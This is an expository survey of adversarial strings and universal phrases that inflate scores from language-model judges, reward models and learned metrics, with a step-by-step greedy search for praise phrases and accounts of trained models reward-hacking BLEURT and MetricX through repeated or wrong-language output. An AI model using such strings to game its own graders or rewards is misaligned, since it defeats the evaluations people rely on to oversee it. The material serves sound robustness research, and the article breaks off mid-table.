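# Optimized Token Sequences That Fool Language-Model Judges

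## What a judge computes and what an attacker can change

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades text. It receives a question, one or more answers, and instructions, and it returns a score, a choice between answers, or a yes or no. Developers use these judges mainly because human graders are slow and expensive. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out that it may take weeks or months to collect enough human votes for a new model on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models.

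An attacker can make a judge overrate an answer by adding a string of tokens to it. Attackers write some of these strings by hand and find others with a search algorithm that tries many candidates and keeps those that raise the score. A string found by search is called an optimized sequence, and it often means nothing to a human reader. A string that works on many different answers is called a universal phrase.

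### From tokens to a verdict

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) describes how a model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next, adds one token to the end, and repeats the process.

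The model first computes a raw number for each token, called a logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the software raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. If one token's logit rises by 1 relative to another's, its odds against that token are multiplied by about 2.72. Many programs report the logarithm of the probability instead, called the log-probability or "logprob".

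A prompted judge is a language model given a grading prompt. Besides the text under evaluation, the prompt may contain task instructions, criteria, worked examples and a template (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*). The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, and its verdict is the next token. Every token in the text under evaluation, sensible or not, can therefore shift the logits of the verdict.

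### Five kinds of judge

In absolute scoring, the judge gives one response a grade, say from 1 to 5. The simplest method is to take the digit that the model prints. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, found two faults with this. On some tasks a single digit, such as 3, dominated, and the models mostly printed whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so that many texts tied. They proposed weighting each possible grade by its probability:

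score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + K × P(K)

Here K is the top grade, and the formula is often shortened to the sum of k × P(k). The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides each grade's probability by the total probability of all the grades, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary.

Suppose a judge assigns the tokens 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05, and other tokens the remaining 0.05. The weighted sum is 2.90, and dividing by 0.95 gives a score of 3.05. An attacker then adds one token to the response, and the five probabilities become 0.03, 0.10, 0.42, 0.30 and 0.10. The score rises to 3.36, but the printed digit is still 3, so only an attacker who sees the probabilities would know to keep the token and look for another.

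The weighted score is also more accurate than the single most likely verdict. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that it matched human preferences better in 92 of 120 cases. Later work still uses it, including *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026). Wang and colleagues also found that when a judge writes out its reasoning first, it spreads its probability less widely over the grades. That would leave a search with fewer of these small movements to follow.

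In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two responses and names the better one. Judges often favor a response for its position, so careful evaluators run the comparison in both orders. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, write F(A, B) for the probability that the judge prefers A when A comes first, and average:

P(A is better) = ½ × [F(A, B) + 1 − F(B, A)]

Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.90 when A comes first. When B comes first, the judge gives B 0.40, which leaves 0.60 for A. A's average is 0.75. Now suppose an attacker appends a string to B that works only when B comes second, and it cuts A's 0.90 to 0.50. A's average drops to 0.55, and A still wins. So a string that works in only one position may not be enough to make B win. With more than two candidates, Raina and colleagues average each response's probabilities over all the comparisons and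 rank the responses by the result.

A binary verifier answers Yes or No to whether a response is correct. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers that receive the question, a reference answer and the response, and the model being trained gets a reward of 1 for a Yes and 0 for a No. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) reduces the verdict to one number, the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes". "Yes" has about 12% of the two words' combined probability when this gap is 2, and about 88% when it is −2. The attacker only has to push the gap below zero, and the reward doesn't depend on how far below it goes.

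A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs only a number. Developers use this number in reinforcement learning to train another model to produce responses that score higher. The scale has no fixed maximum, and a reward of 17 means little unless it is compared with the rewards for other responses to the same prompt.

Learned metrics, such as BLEURT and COMET, are models trained to predict human ratings of generated text, usually by comparing it with a reference text. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses BLEURT on a scale from 0 to 1. In a sample of 200 outputs, BLEURT's scores had a rank correlation of 0.868 with human ratings of correctness. A metric like this has no written instructions that an attacker could imitate or countermand, so an attack has to target the scoring function.

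### The attacker's position

In the threat model that Li and colleagues set out for their RobustJudge test framework, the attacker controls only the response. The attacker cannot edit the judge's instructions or weights, tamper with data in transit or see the competing responses. Encryption and digital signatures do not prevent this attack, because the string arrives in a response that the attacker is entitled to submit.

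Studies differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, assume that the attacker knows the question and the judge's prompt, since benchmark papers often publish that prompt. Their attacker doesn't know how many competing responses there are or where in the prompt the malicious response will appear. Zheng and colleagues also withhold the test questions, so their attacker has to submit one fixed text as the answer to every question.

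An attacker can put the string at the end or the start of the response, or replace the whole response with it. Replacement makes for a clean experiment, but Li and colleagues, who tested it in *AdvJudge-Zero*, treat it as a worst case and consider appending the string to a wrong solution a more realistic test.

Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Raina and colleagues give the usual definition, in which a small addition δ to an input x changes the system's output while the difference a person would perceive between x and x + δ stays below some limit. A slightly altered photograph can look untouched, but anyone can see five stray words at the end of an essay. For judges, the second condition therefore has to concern the answer's merit, so that a human grader would give the altered response the same mark as before or a lower one.

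Such a string could help someone competing on a leaderboard or taking a graded exam. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model, and a high win rate is good publicity for a new release. Zheng and colleagues reached top-ranked win rates there with a "null model" that returns the same text whatever the question. Raina and colleagues note that institutions already use language models to assess the written work of real candidates, and a student could memorize a phrase of a few tokens.

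Preference labels are a less obvious target. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge replaces human annotators in labeling which of two responses is better, and developers train a model on those labels. Shi and colleagues describe an attacker who plants doctored text online, hoping it will end up in such a dataset. If it did, the attacker would change how the trained model behaves, rather than gain a better rank or grade.

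### Levels of access

How an attacker can search depends on what the judge gives back.

| Access | What the attacker has | What a search can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The judge's weights | Gradients, which estimate how swapping any token would change the verdict |
| Log-probability | Queries that return the probability of each possible verdict | Whether a change helped, even if the verdict stayed the same |
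| Score-only | Queries that return only the final score or verdict | Whether a change moved the final result |
| None | No queries before submission | Nothing about the target itself |

The provider decides which row applies to a commercial judge, and that can change. In 2023 OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for GPT-4, so Liu and colleagues sampled its verdict 20 times and used the frequencies instead. OpenAI's interface supplied token log probabilities by the time of *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), which scores companies' climate disclosures with language models.

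An attacker can estimate the score from samples in the same way, but the estimate is imprecise. In the example above, the added token raised the score from 3.05 to 3.36. An average of 20 samples from either distribution has a standard error of about 0.2, so an attacker who draws 20 samples before the change and 20 after would often miss the improvement.

Score-only access helps an attacker more against a reward model, because its output is already a finely graded number. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model using only that number. Scores from prompted judges can also be enough to guide an attack. The attack in *Turning Bias into Bugs* uses only returned scores to learn which style changes raise a judge's scores, although it makes readable edits and does not search for token strings.

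An attacker with no access to the target judge optimizes the string against a surrogate, a judge the attacker controls, and relies on transfer, which means that the string also works on a judge it was not optimized against. The attacker hopes that models with similar training data and architecture share some weaknesses. Raina and colleagues searched for phrases on FlanT5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter model, and then tried them on Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5.

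### Why a search finds such strings

Training fits a judge to ordinary text. For instance, the human ratings used to train a reward model are of answers that somebody might plausibly write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token strings, and nearly all of them are unlike anything in the training data. The judge still computes a score for each one, though no human rating constrained that score. Some of these scores are far too high, and an attacker can search for the strings that produce them.

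A reward model can score random nonsense low and still score nonsense found by an attacker's search above coherent answers. Zhang and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. It gave answers by GPT-5 an average reward of 17.48 and random strings of 2,048 tokens an average of −3.42. Gibberish from their trained attacker averaged 33.64 with one method of scrambling the tokens and 43.78 with another.

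Gupta and Joshi (2026) distinguish random from systematic errors in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic verifiers. An error is random if, once we know whether the response is correct, it doesn't depend on anything else about the response. It is systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A search can't exploit random errors, because a string that fools the judge once by chance won't keep doing so. A systematic error recurs whenever its trigger does. It can therefore do harm even without an attacker, since a model in reinforcement learning may find the trigger by chance and learn to repeat it.

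Disagreement between judges can also reveal weak spots. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains an attacker to write responses that the target reward model scores high and a second reward model scores low. The reasoning is that wide disagreement marks text unlike the models' training data.

Unfamiliar text is only part of the explanation, however. Zhao and colleagues got verifiers to accept a single punctuation mark, or a stock phrase for opening a solution, as a correct answer. Both are ordinary text, but they rarely appear alone where a solution should be, so a verifier may have had few such examples to learn from.

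### Three basic measures

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. It is e raised to the negative average log-probability of the tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Li and colleagues report values between 1 and 100 for the strings that AdvJudge-Zero found, compared with a million to a hundred million for strings from gradient-based attacks. Blind guessing from a vocabulary of 50,000 would give a perplexity of 50,000, so at a perplexity of a million the tokens are, on average, 20 times less likely under the model than under blind guessing. Such high values are why some defenders use perplexity as a filter. A different model will give the same text a different perplexity.

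Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the judge gives the result the attacker wanted, but studies define that result differently. Zhang and colleagues use a demanding test, counting a success when gibberish outscores GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. In the RobustJudge framework, Li and colleagues count any rise in a single score that exceeds the change in content quality, even slightly. For pairs, they present a weak answer and a good reference answer in both orders and report how often the judge fails to pick the reference. A judge that always picks the first response would fail in one of the two orders, giving a 50% rate with no attack, so a success rate should be reported with the unattacked rate.

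A verifier's false positive rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts, but the denominator can differ. Gupta and Joshi count all wrong responses, whereas *AdvJudge-Zero* counts only those that the judge correctly rejected before the attack. Suppose a verifier rejects 180 of 200 wrong responses and accepts 20. An attacker then adds a string that turns 90 of the rejections into acceptances, while the 20 responses already accepted stay accepted. The rate is 50% by the *AdvJudge-Zero* count (90 of 180) and 55% over all wrong responses (110 of 200).

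Li and colleagues also separate the rate for one string from the rate for a whole pool, where a response counts as flipped if any string in the pool flips it. Adding strings to a pool can never lower its rate, so a pool of several hundred may have a rate close to 100% even if each string's own rate is much lower.

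## Earlier attacks on learned metrics such as BLEURT and COMET

Before developers began prompting large language models to grade text, they often scored it with smaller models trained for the purpose. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers found fixed phrases and sentences that fooled several of these learned metrics. Most of this research concerns machine translation, where developers still use the metrics and several groups have recently used them as training rewards.

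### How the metrics compute a score

BLEU, an older metric, scores a translation by counting the word sequences it shares with a human translation, called the reference. A good translation that uses different words scores low. BLEURT and COMET learn from human ratings and are meant to compare meaning instead. BLEURT passes the translation and the reference together through BERT, a language model pre-trained on ordinary text, and a final layer turns the result into one number.

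COMET also takes the source sentence. As *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes it, a multilingual encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, and a small network f maps the three lists to a score:

score = f(enc(source), enc(translation), enc(reference))

A variant called COMETKiwi works without the reference.

Two related metrics need no human ratings. BERTScore pairs each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities. BARTScore uses the probability that the language model BART would generate one text from the other.

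### Minimum risk training

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, did not set out to build an attack. They wanted to know what happens to a translation system when developers train it to score high on a given metric. They used minimum risk training, which goes as follows:

1. The translation model produces several candidate translations of a source sentence. Yan and colleagues took 12 from a beam search, which keeps the most probable partial sentences at each step.
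2. The metric scores every candidate against the reference.
3. The training program computes the risk, which is the average loss of the candidates, weighted by how probable the model finds each one. A high metric score means a low loss.
4. The program adjusts the model's weights to reduce the risk, which makes high-scoring candidates more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

For a source x with reference y, the risk is the sum over candidates ŷ of

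P(ŷ | x) × Δ(ŷ, y)

where Δ is the loss. Training minimizes the total over all source sentences.

Suppose three candidates have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the metric scores them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The weighted average score is 0.69. The push on each candidate is its probability times its score minus that average, or −0.045, +0.003 and +0.042. Training therefore pushes the most probable candidate down, and nearly all of the upward push goes to the one that scored 0.9. Over thousands of steps, the model shifts toward whatever the metric scores highest.

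The method needs gradients of the translation model but only scores from the metric. In the terms used for judges, this is score-only access.

### Universal translations

Yan and colleagues first trained ordinary translation models between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. They then continued training each model with one metric at a time and tracked the scores from the other metrics. UniTE, in the last row below, is another metric trained on human ratings. The changes are for English to German, and a fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

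| Metric used for training | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −574% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −435% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | +13% |
| UniTE (reference only) | +19% | −32% | +3% |

For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the model trained on BLEURT returned the same German text instead of a translation. The text was a clumsy passage praising a hotel's location and staff, with one word misspelled. For another 386 sentences, the model returned a copy that differed by one capital letter. BLEURT scored the text 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against the single letter "a". Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation because it scores well whatever the reference. It is similar to a universal phrase used on a judge, but it replaces the whole response.

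BLEURT's weakness depended on the target language. Training translation models on BLEURT ruined translation into German and Chinese, and halved BLEU scores for Finnish. When the target language was English, BLEU fell by at most 7% and COMET rose, so testing BLEURT only on English output would have missed the problem.

Training translation models on BARTScore lowered their scores on the other metrics in all six translation directions, though only slightly from Finnish to English. The German-to-English model ended up repeating the name of a holiday island. Yan and colleagues also found suffixes that could be added to a correct translation without lowering its score when they used a version of BARTScore that measures only how probable the reference is given the translation.

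Yan and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that the German training corpus contains many hotel reviews, so a translation model easily produces such sentences, and BLEURT's training data also draws on translation corpora. The second is that BARTScore gives high scores to text that a language model generates easily, and repetition is easy to generate. The first cause explains the hotel theme well, but it is less clear why BLEURT should rate praise of a hotel as a near match for "123". They did not retrain BLEURT on other data to find out.

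Yan and colleagues found no universal translation for COMET, though BLEU fell in every translation direction when they trained on COMET. The lack of a universal translation is limited evidence that COMET is robust. Its score rose together with UniTE's, but both metrics build on the same pre-trained model, XLM-RoBERTa, and could share a flaw. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reveal a flaw that all the metrics share.

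Their remedy is to add a signal about individual words. One version mixes minimum risk training with the ordinary training loss, which rewards the model for predicting each word of the reference:

loss = λ × (minimum risk loss) + (1 − λ) × (ordinary loss)

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore held steady and the metrics trained on human ratings rose. The other version trains on two metrics at once. To check for repeated output, Yan and colleagues measured the entropy of the test translations, which is highest when every sentence is different. The reference translations had an entropy of 11.55, the maximum for 3,003 sentences, while the output of the model trained on BLEURT alone had 6.58, equivalent to about 96 sentences used equally often. Training on BLEURT together with either BERTScore or COMET raised the entropy to 11.55.

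Both remedies protect the translation model during training but leave BLEURT unchanged, so anyone who submitted the hotel passage to it would still get a high score.

### Rewarding bad text and over-penalizing small changes

A metric can also fail in the opposite direction, by penalizing a small change too heavily. Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, tested BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET for this failure. They ran four search methods on 19,000 German-to-English translations, replacing, inserting or deleting words or altering characters. They counted a change if it lowered the metric's score by more than one standard deviation and raised the text's perplexity by no more than 10.

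The most effective method against BERTScore and BLEURT used a language model to fill in replacement words. It found a qualifying change for more than 98% of translations with those two metrics, but for only about a fifth with COMET. COMET was more sensitive to deleted words, and deletion worked on at least half of the translations. Character changes never worked on more than 18%.

A new word can really make a translation worse, so a success rate of 98% does not mean that the metric was wrong 98% of the time. Huang and Baldwin therefore collected human ratings for 2,800 of the altered translations and their originals. They compared the drop in the metric's score with the drop in the human rating for 36 combinations of metric, search method and year of data, and the metric's drop was significantly larger in 25. In one case, the search changed "a large pot" to "a large casserole", and COMET's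 score fell by 2.44 standard deviations while the human rating fell by 0.95.

An attacker who controls only one response and wants a better score for it gains little from over-penalizing. For testing a judge, the dangerous failure is high scores for bad text, and a low rate of over-penalizing does not show how often that happens.

In *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, Mu and Lim (2022) found that a single punctuation mark, submitted as the summary of any article, averages about 89.2 out of 100 under BERTScore's default settings, higher than any real summarization system they compared. In one example, the mark scored 88.47, a string of scrambled characters scored 87.00, and a good summary scored 85.56. These scores are so close that a small quirk of the metric can outweigh the difference between a summary and nonsense.

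Mu and Lim also attacked ROUGE, a metric that counts the words and word sequences a summary shares with a reference. They trained a model to predict which words of an article the reference summary would contain, then strung together fragments of the article that held those words. The resulting broken English scored higher than the best summarizers on two versions of ROUGE. Joining it to the scrambled characters produced one text that scored well on both kinds of metric.

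The BERTScore result contrasts with that of Yan and colleagues, who trained on BERTScore and saw no problems. The tasks differ, but so do the searches. Minimum risk training starts from fluent translations and moves in small steps, and with BERTScore it reached its best score within 300 steps. A lone punctuation mark is very different from a fluent translation. A metric can therefore hold up under one search and fail under another, which is a further reason for caution about COMET.

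### A phrase that raises speaking-test scores

The universal phrase for judges developed directly from work on language testing. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks On Spoken Language Assessment Systems*, Raina, Gales and Knill (2020) attacked a grader for Linguaskill Business, an English exam. In the section of the exam they chose, candidates talk for up to a minute on a set topic. Speech recognition turns the answer into text, and a neural network built on BERT gives it a score from 0 to 6.

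The researchers looked for one phrase that would raise the average score of all candidates when added to the end of their answers. Trying every word in the vocabulary would have taken too many queries, so they first used a simpler grader of their own to pick the 100 most promising words. They then built the phrase by greedy search, at each step adding the word that most raised the real grader's average. A six-word phrase requires 600 trials, each run on 200 candidates' answers, for a total of 120,000 gradings.

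On 202 other candidates, a six-word phrase raised the average score from 3.49 to 4.33, and a 20-word phrase raised it to about 5.7. Random phrases of the same length did not help. The share of scores within half a grade of the human experts' scores fell from 59.9% to 27.2%, but the correlation with the experts' scores fell only from 0.749 to 0.700, because the phrase raised nearly everyone's score and mostly preserved the ranking. An exam board that monitored only the correlation might not notice the attack.

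The six words still worked at the start of an answer (4.08) or in the middle (4.13). On a different section of the exam and on a more general test, the gain was about half as large. Other graders gave mixed results. The score from a more traditional grader, which computes hand-designed features of the text, rose by only 0.14. When Raina, Gales and Knill optimized a separate phrase against that grader, the phrase raised scores by 0.53 on a neural network that used the same features and by just 0.05 on the BERT-based grader. In this experiment, the phrase transferred between graders that used the same features, even though their models differed.

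Their best detector also uses that gap, flagging an answer if the BERT-based grader scores it much higher than the traditional one does. It outperformed perplexity, but an attacker who knew about the detector and searched for a phrase to evade it could still raise the average score to 4.15.

The experiment added the phrase to transcripts without anyone speaking it aloud. Speech recognition got about one word in five wrong on this exam, so a candidate who recited the phrase might well gain less.

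### UniEval, a specialist that mostly held up

Four years later, Raina and colleagues ran a similar greedy search against UniEval, a model fine-tuned to evaluate summaries, as a comparison for their attack on prompted judges. UniEval scores each quality of a summary from 0 to 1, and they searched for a separate four-word phrase for each quality.

| Quality | No phrase | With four words |
|---|---|---|
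| Overall | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Coherence | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Consistency | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Fluency | 0.74 | 0.77 |

A search for a higher score can end up lowering it because the algorithm must add a word at each step, even if every available word lowers the score. The first word lowered the summary's overall score by 0.10, and later words recovered only part of that loss. Fluency was the exception, although the first word cut that score to 0.55 before the second raised it to 0.77.

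The same kind of search pushed a prompted FlanT5-xl judge close to its top grade on the same summaries, so UniEval, the fine-tuned model, was clearly the harder target. How much harder is uncertain, because Raina and colleagues only added words from an English word list, always at the end, and did not try gradients or arbitrary tokens on UniEval. BLEURT was also trained specifically for evaluation, and it failed badly when the search could rewrite the whole text.

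### Metrics as training rewards since 2025

Recent translation systems are large language models, and developers often train them by reinforcement learning with a metric as the reward. This recreates the conditions of the BLEURT experiment, though for a different purpose. *R1-T1* (2025) rewards the model with COMET's score against a reference. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) uses BLEU, COMETKiwi or the sum of the two. *DeepTrans* (2025) argues that COMET is poorly calibrated as a training goal and works badly for literature. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several translations of a sentence and reinforces those that score above the group's average, much as in the worked example above.

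Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) report a new form of the old failure in *Mending the Holes*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward from MetricX, a leading metric that can score a translation with or without a reference. They had no references, so the reward depended only on the source and the output. The share of output in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43% because MetricX does not check which language the user asked for, so a fluent Korean translation could score well when the task was to translate into Chinese.

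A much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, learned to write every translation twice. MetricX receives its inputs joined into one text, so the second copy sat where a reference would normally go, and the metric apparently scored the translation against itself. The larger models never learned to do this.

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues repaired the reward in two steps. Output in the wrong language gets −25, the lowest possible score. Other output gets its MetricX score plus a bonus for how well its words align with those of the source, which discourages padding and omissions. The language check alone cut the share of wrong-language output to 3.96%, but translations averaged 79 tokens, compared with 62 in the references. xCOMET, a relative of COMET not used in the reward, scored these long translations slightly higher than those from the full repair, while BLEU-style word matching scored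 them far lower. In the final human comparison, annotators preferred the repaired model to the original in 42% of cases for Azerbaijani to Portuguese and 51% for English to Kannada, with ties in 34% and 39%.

xCOMET's mistake fits a broader finding. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, studied systems that use a metric to filter training data or to choose between candidate translations. The scores of related metrics became distorted as well, even though nobody had optimized for them. Checking a suspicious result with a second learned metric is therefore a weak test if the two have similar origins.

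Developers now often build safeguards into the reward. *PEGRL* (2026) combines COMETKiwi with a word- or character-matching metric and penalizes excessively long output. But such terms may only delay a collapse. To make harder test sets, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a model to rewrite English sentences so that their translations would score low. Their reward included terms for grammar, length and similarity to the original sentence. After 2,000 steps the rewrites were still varied and readable. By step 3,500 the model was repeating one word excessively, and the pair "high high" appeared 1,965 times. The researchers kept the earlier version, which they had chosen by tracking repeated word pairs as well as the score.

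## Finding a universal phrase by greedy search

Raina, Liusie and Gales mainly targeted prompted judges and included UniEval only for comparison. In *Grammatical Error Correction Systems for Automated Assessment*, Raina, Lu and Gales had already studied universal attacks on systems that grade a learner's writing by how few corrections a grammar model makes to it. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina and colleagues looked for a phrase of up to four English words that would raise a judge's assessment of almost any response that ended with it.

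### The objective

Suppose there are M contexts, such as news articles, and N responses to each, such as summaries. The attacker adds a phrase δ to one response, leaves its rivals alone, and has the judge rank all N. The attacker then does the same for every other response in turn. The quantity to minimize is the average rank of the altered response:

average rank(δ) = (1 / NM) × Σ (rank of a response when it alone ends in δ)

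The sum runs over all N responses in all M contexts, and rank 1 is the best. With no phrase, the average is exactly the middle rank, which is 8.50 for 16 responses and 3.50 for six. Only one response carries the phrase at a time, so a perfect phrase would put each response first in its turn and bring the average down to 1.

Working out average ranks for every possible phrase takes a lot of computing, so Raina and colleagues maximized the average score instead. If δ is the phrase so far, the search picks

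next word = the word w with the highest average of score(x + δ + w)

where x stands for each text in a small search set. The average score also has the advantage of registering a slight improvement that leaves the rank unchanged. For absolute scoring, the score is the probability-weighted grade, so the attacker needs log-probability access but no gradients.

### The search step by step

1. Start with an empty phrase and a small set of texts.
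2. Take a word from the vocabulary, add it to the end of the phrase, and add the result to the end of every text.
3. Have the judge grade the altered texts, and average the grades.
4. Do this for every other word in the vocabulary, then keep the word with the highest average.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the phrase has four words.

Suppose the search set has two summaries and the vocabulary has three words: "flawless", "therefore" and "complete". The judge might give these grades:

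| Phrase | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.30 |
| flawless | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.00 |
| therefore | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.30 |
| complete | 3.5 | 4.3 | 3.90 |
| flawless flawless | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.90 |
| flawless therefore | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.70 |
| flawless complete | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.95 |

In the first round, "complete" raises Summary 2's score more, but the search keeps "flawless" because its average is higher. In the second round, "flawless complete" has the highest average, 3.95. That is lower than the 4.00 for "flawless" alone, but the algorithm has to add a word, so it keeps the longer phrase. The judge might have given "complete flawless" an average of 4.40, but the search never tests that phrase because it dropped "complete" as a first word.

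In exchange for these blind spots, the attacker gets a faster search. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the vocabulary at 20,000 words and the number of judge calls for a four-word search at 20,000 × 4 × n, where n is the number of texts. With 40 texts, that comes to 3.2 million calls. Trying every four-word phrase would mean testing 1.6 × 10¹⁷ phrases on each text.

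Even 3.2 million gradings are practical only on a small model that the attacker runs. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* describes a new search on its training data as computationally infeasible, so the baseline for its own attack is a universal phrase that Raina and colleagues had already found. Anyone testing a judge with limited compute can first narrow the vocabulary using a grader that takes less compute to run, as in the speaking-test attack.

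### The experiment

Raina and colleagues used two collections of machine-written text with human ratings. SummEval has 100 news passages with 16 summaries of each, rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. TopicalChat has 60 dialogues with six possible responses to each, rated for coherence, continuity, engagingness and naturalness. In both, the overall rating is the average of the four ratings.

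The judge, FlanT5-xl, either graded responses from 1 to 5 or compared them in pairs, always in both orders. Raina and colleagues searched for the phrase on 20% of the passages or dialogues and tested it on the other 80%. The search used responses written by only two of the systems, which gave 40 summaries from SummEval and 24 responses from TopicalChat. The test therefore covered new passages and dialogues, and most of the responses came from systems not used in the search. The candidate words came from the English word list in NLTK, a language-processing toolkit.

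They ran a separate search for each combination of dataset, type of judging (scoring or comparing) and quality judged. Besides overall quality, they chose consistency for SummEval and continuity for TopicalChat, because FlanT5-xl's accuracy on these two qualities differed least between scoring and comparing.

### Absolute scoring

On SummEval, adding a four-word phrase to a summary raised the mean score for overall quality from 3.73 to 4.74 and moved the average rank from 8.50 to 1.03, so the altered summary beat all 15 others nearly every time. With only two words, the average rank was 1.18. The four-word phrase also worked beyond the two summarization systems used in the search, with average scores between 4.62 and 4.77 for all 16 systems.

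The ranks moved so far partly because FlanT5-xl gave the systems similar scores to begin with. Without a phrase, their averages ranged from 3.61 to 3.79, a difference of only 0.18, while the phrase added about 1.0. The same increase would move a system up fewer places if the judge's scores were more spread out. Testers should therefore report the change in score as well as the change in rank.

On TopicalChat, where scores started lower, each added word helped:

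| Words in phrase | Mean score, overall quality | Average rank out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.93 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 3.61 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 4.12 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 4.42 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 4.63 | 1.07 |

Consistency on SummEval was harder to inflate. Adding one word brought the average rank to 3.51. Adding three brought it to 1.71 and raised the mean score from 3.88 to 4.35. The published four-word results match the three-word results to two decimals for all 16 systems. A fourth word would almost certainly have changed at least one of those averages, so the four-word results may be a copying error.

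Raina and colleagues also ran the search directly on Llama-2-7B. Their plots show that this worked at least as well as carrying over phrases from FlanT5-xl, and the altered text again took the top rank. The weakness was therefore not limited to FlanT5-xl, though both models are small by 2026 standards. Larger judges can also fail at absolute scoring. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li and colleagues used strings they found by a different method to raise LMUnit-70B's average grade for rejected answers from 2.68 to 4.16 out of 5.

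### Why the phrases are mostly praise

The phrases for absolute scoring consist mostly of compliments, although the search was not instructed to look for them. "Superexcellently" and "impeccable" each appear in two of the four phrases. The phrases also fit the quality being judged. The one for consistency includes "uncontradictedly", and the one for continuity includes "continuous".

The layout of the prompt is a likely reason. The prompt contains the instructions, the article, the summary, and then a short form with the name of the quality and a blank for the score, so a phrase at the end of the summary comes only a few tokens before the score. The template has no closing mark after the summary, so a judge could easily treat praise at the end as the start of the evaluation. Because high scores tend to follow praise in ordinary text, the language model would then be likely to predict a high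 score.

The phrases found for UniEval, the fine-tuned evaluator that mostly resisted the attack, fit this explanation. They include words such as "boggle" and "ashore", which don't express praise. UniEval was trained to score text using examples made for that purpose, so imitating an evaluator's language may have helped less.

The word list also helps explain why the search found praise. A search restricted to English words cannot return a digit, a punctuation mark or a fragment of code. Praise may just be the most effective option among the listed words, and a search over all tokens might have found something else.

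It is less clear why the search so often selected rare words over plain ones like "excellent". Token counts may be part of the reason. A model's tokenizer usually splits a word like "superexcellently" into several tokens, so a rare word can contain more praise than a common one while still counting as one word. A four-word phrase may be ten or more tokens long.

Raina and colleagues did not compare their phrases with hand-picked praise, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect required a search. Anyone repeating the test could find out with little extra work by adding two controls of the same length, one of obvious compliments and one of random words. The random words are needed because any odd ending might shift a judge's scores.

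Newer judges may also be able to recognize praise as manipulation. According to *Turning Bias into Bugs*, modern judges can detect trigger phrases because of their safety and instruction-following training. If an old phrase rarely works on a new judge, that is therefore only weak evidence that a new search against that judge would fail.

### Pairwise comparison held up better

Raina and colleagues ran the same search on FlanT5-xl as a pairwise judge, to raise the probability that the altered response wins. The table gives the results for four words. Scores and win probabilities are on different scales, so the fair comparison is by rank.

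| Task | Mean score | Rank when scoring | Win probability | Rank when comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, overall | 3.73 → 4.74 | 8.50 → 1.03 | 50.0% → 51.3% | 8.50 → 7.96 |
| SummEval, consistency | 3.88 → 4.35 | 8.50 → 1.71 | 50.0% → 57.1% | 8.50 → 6.32 |
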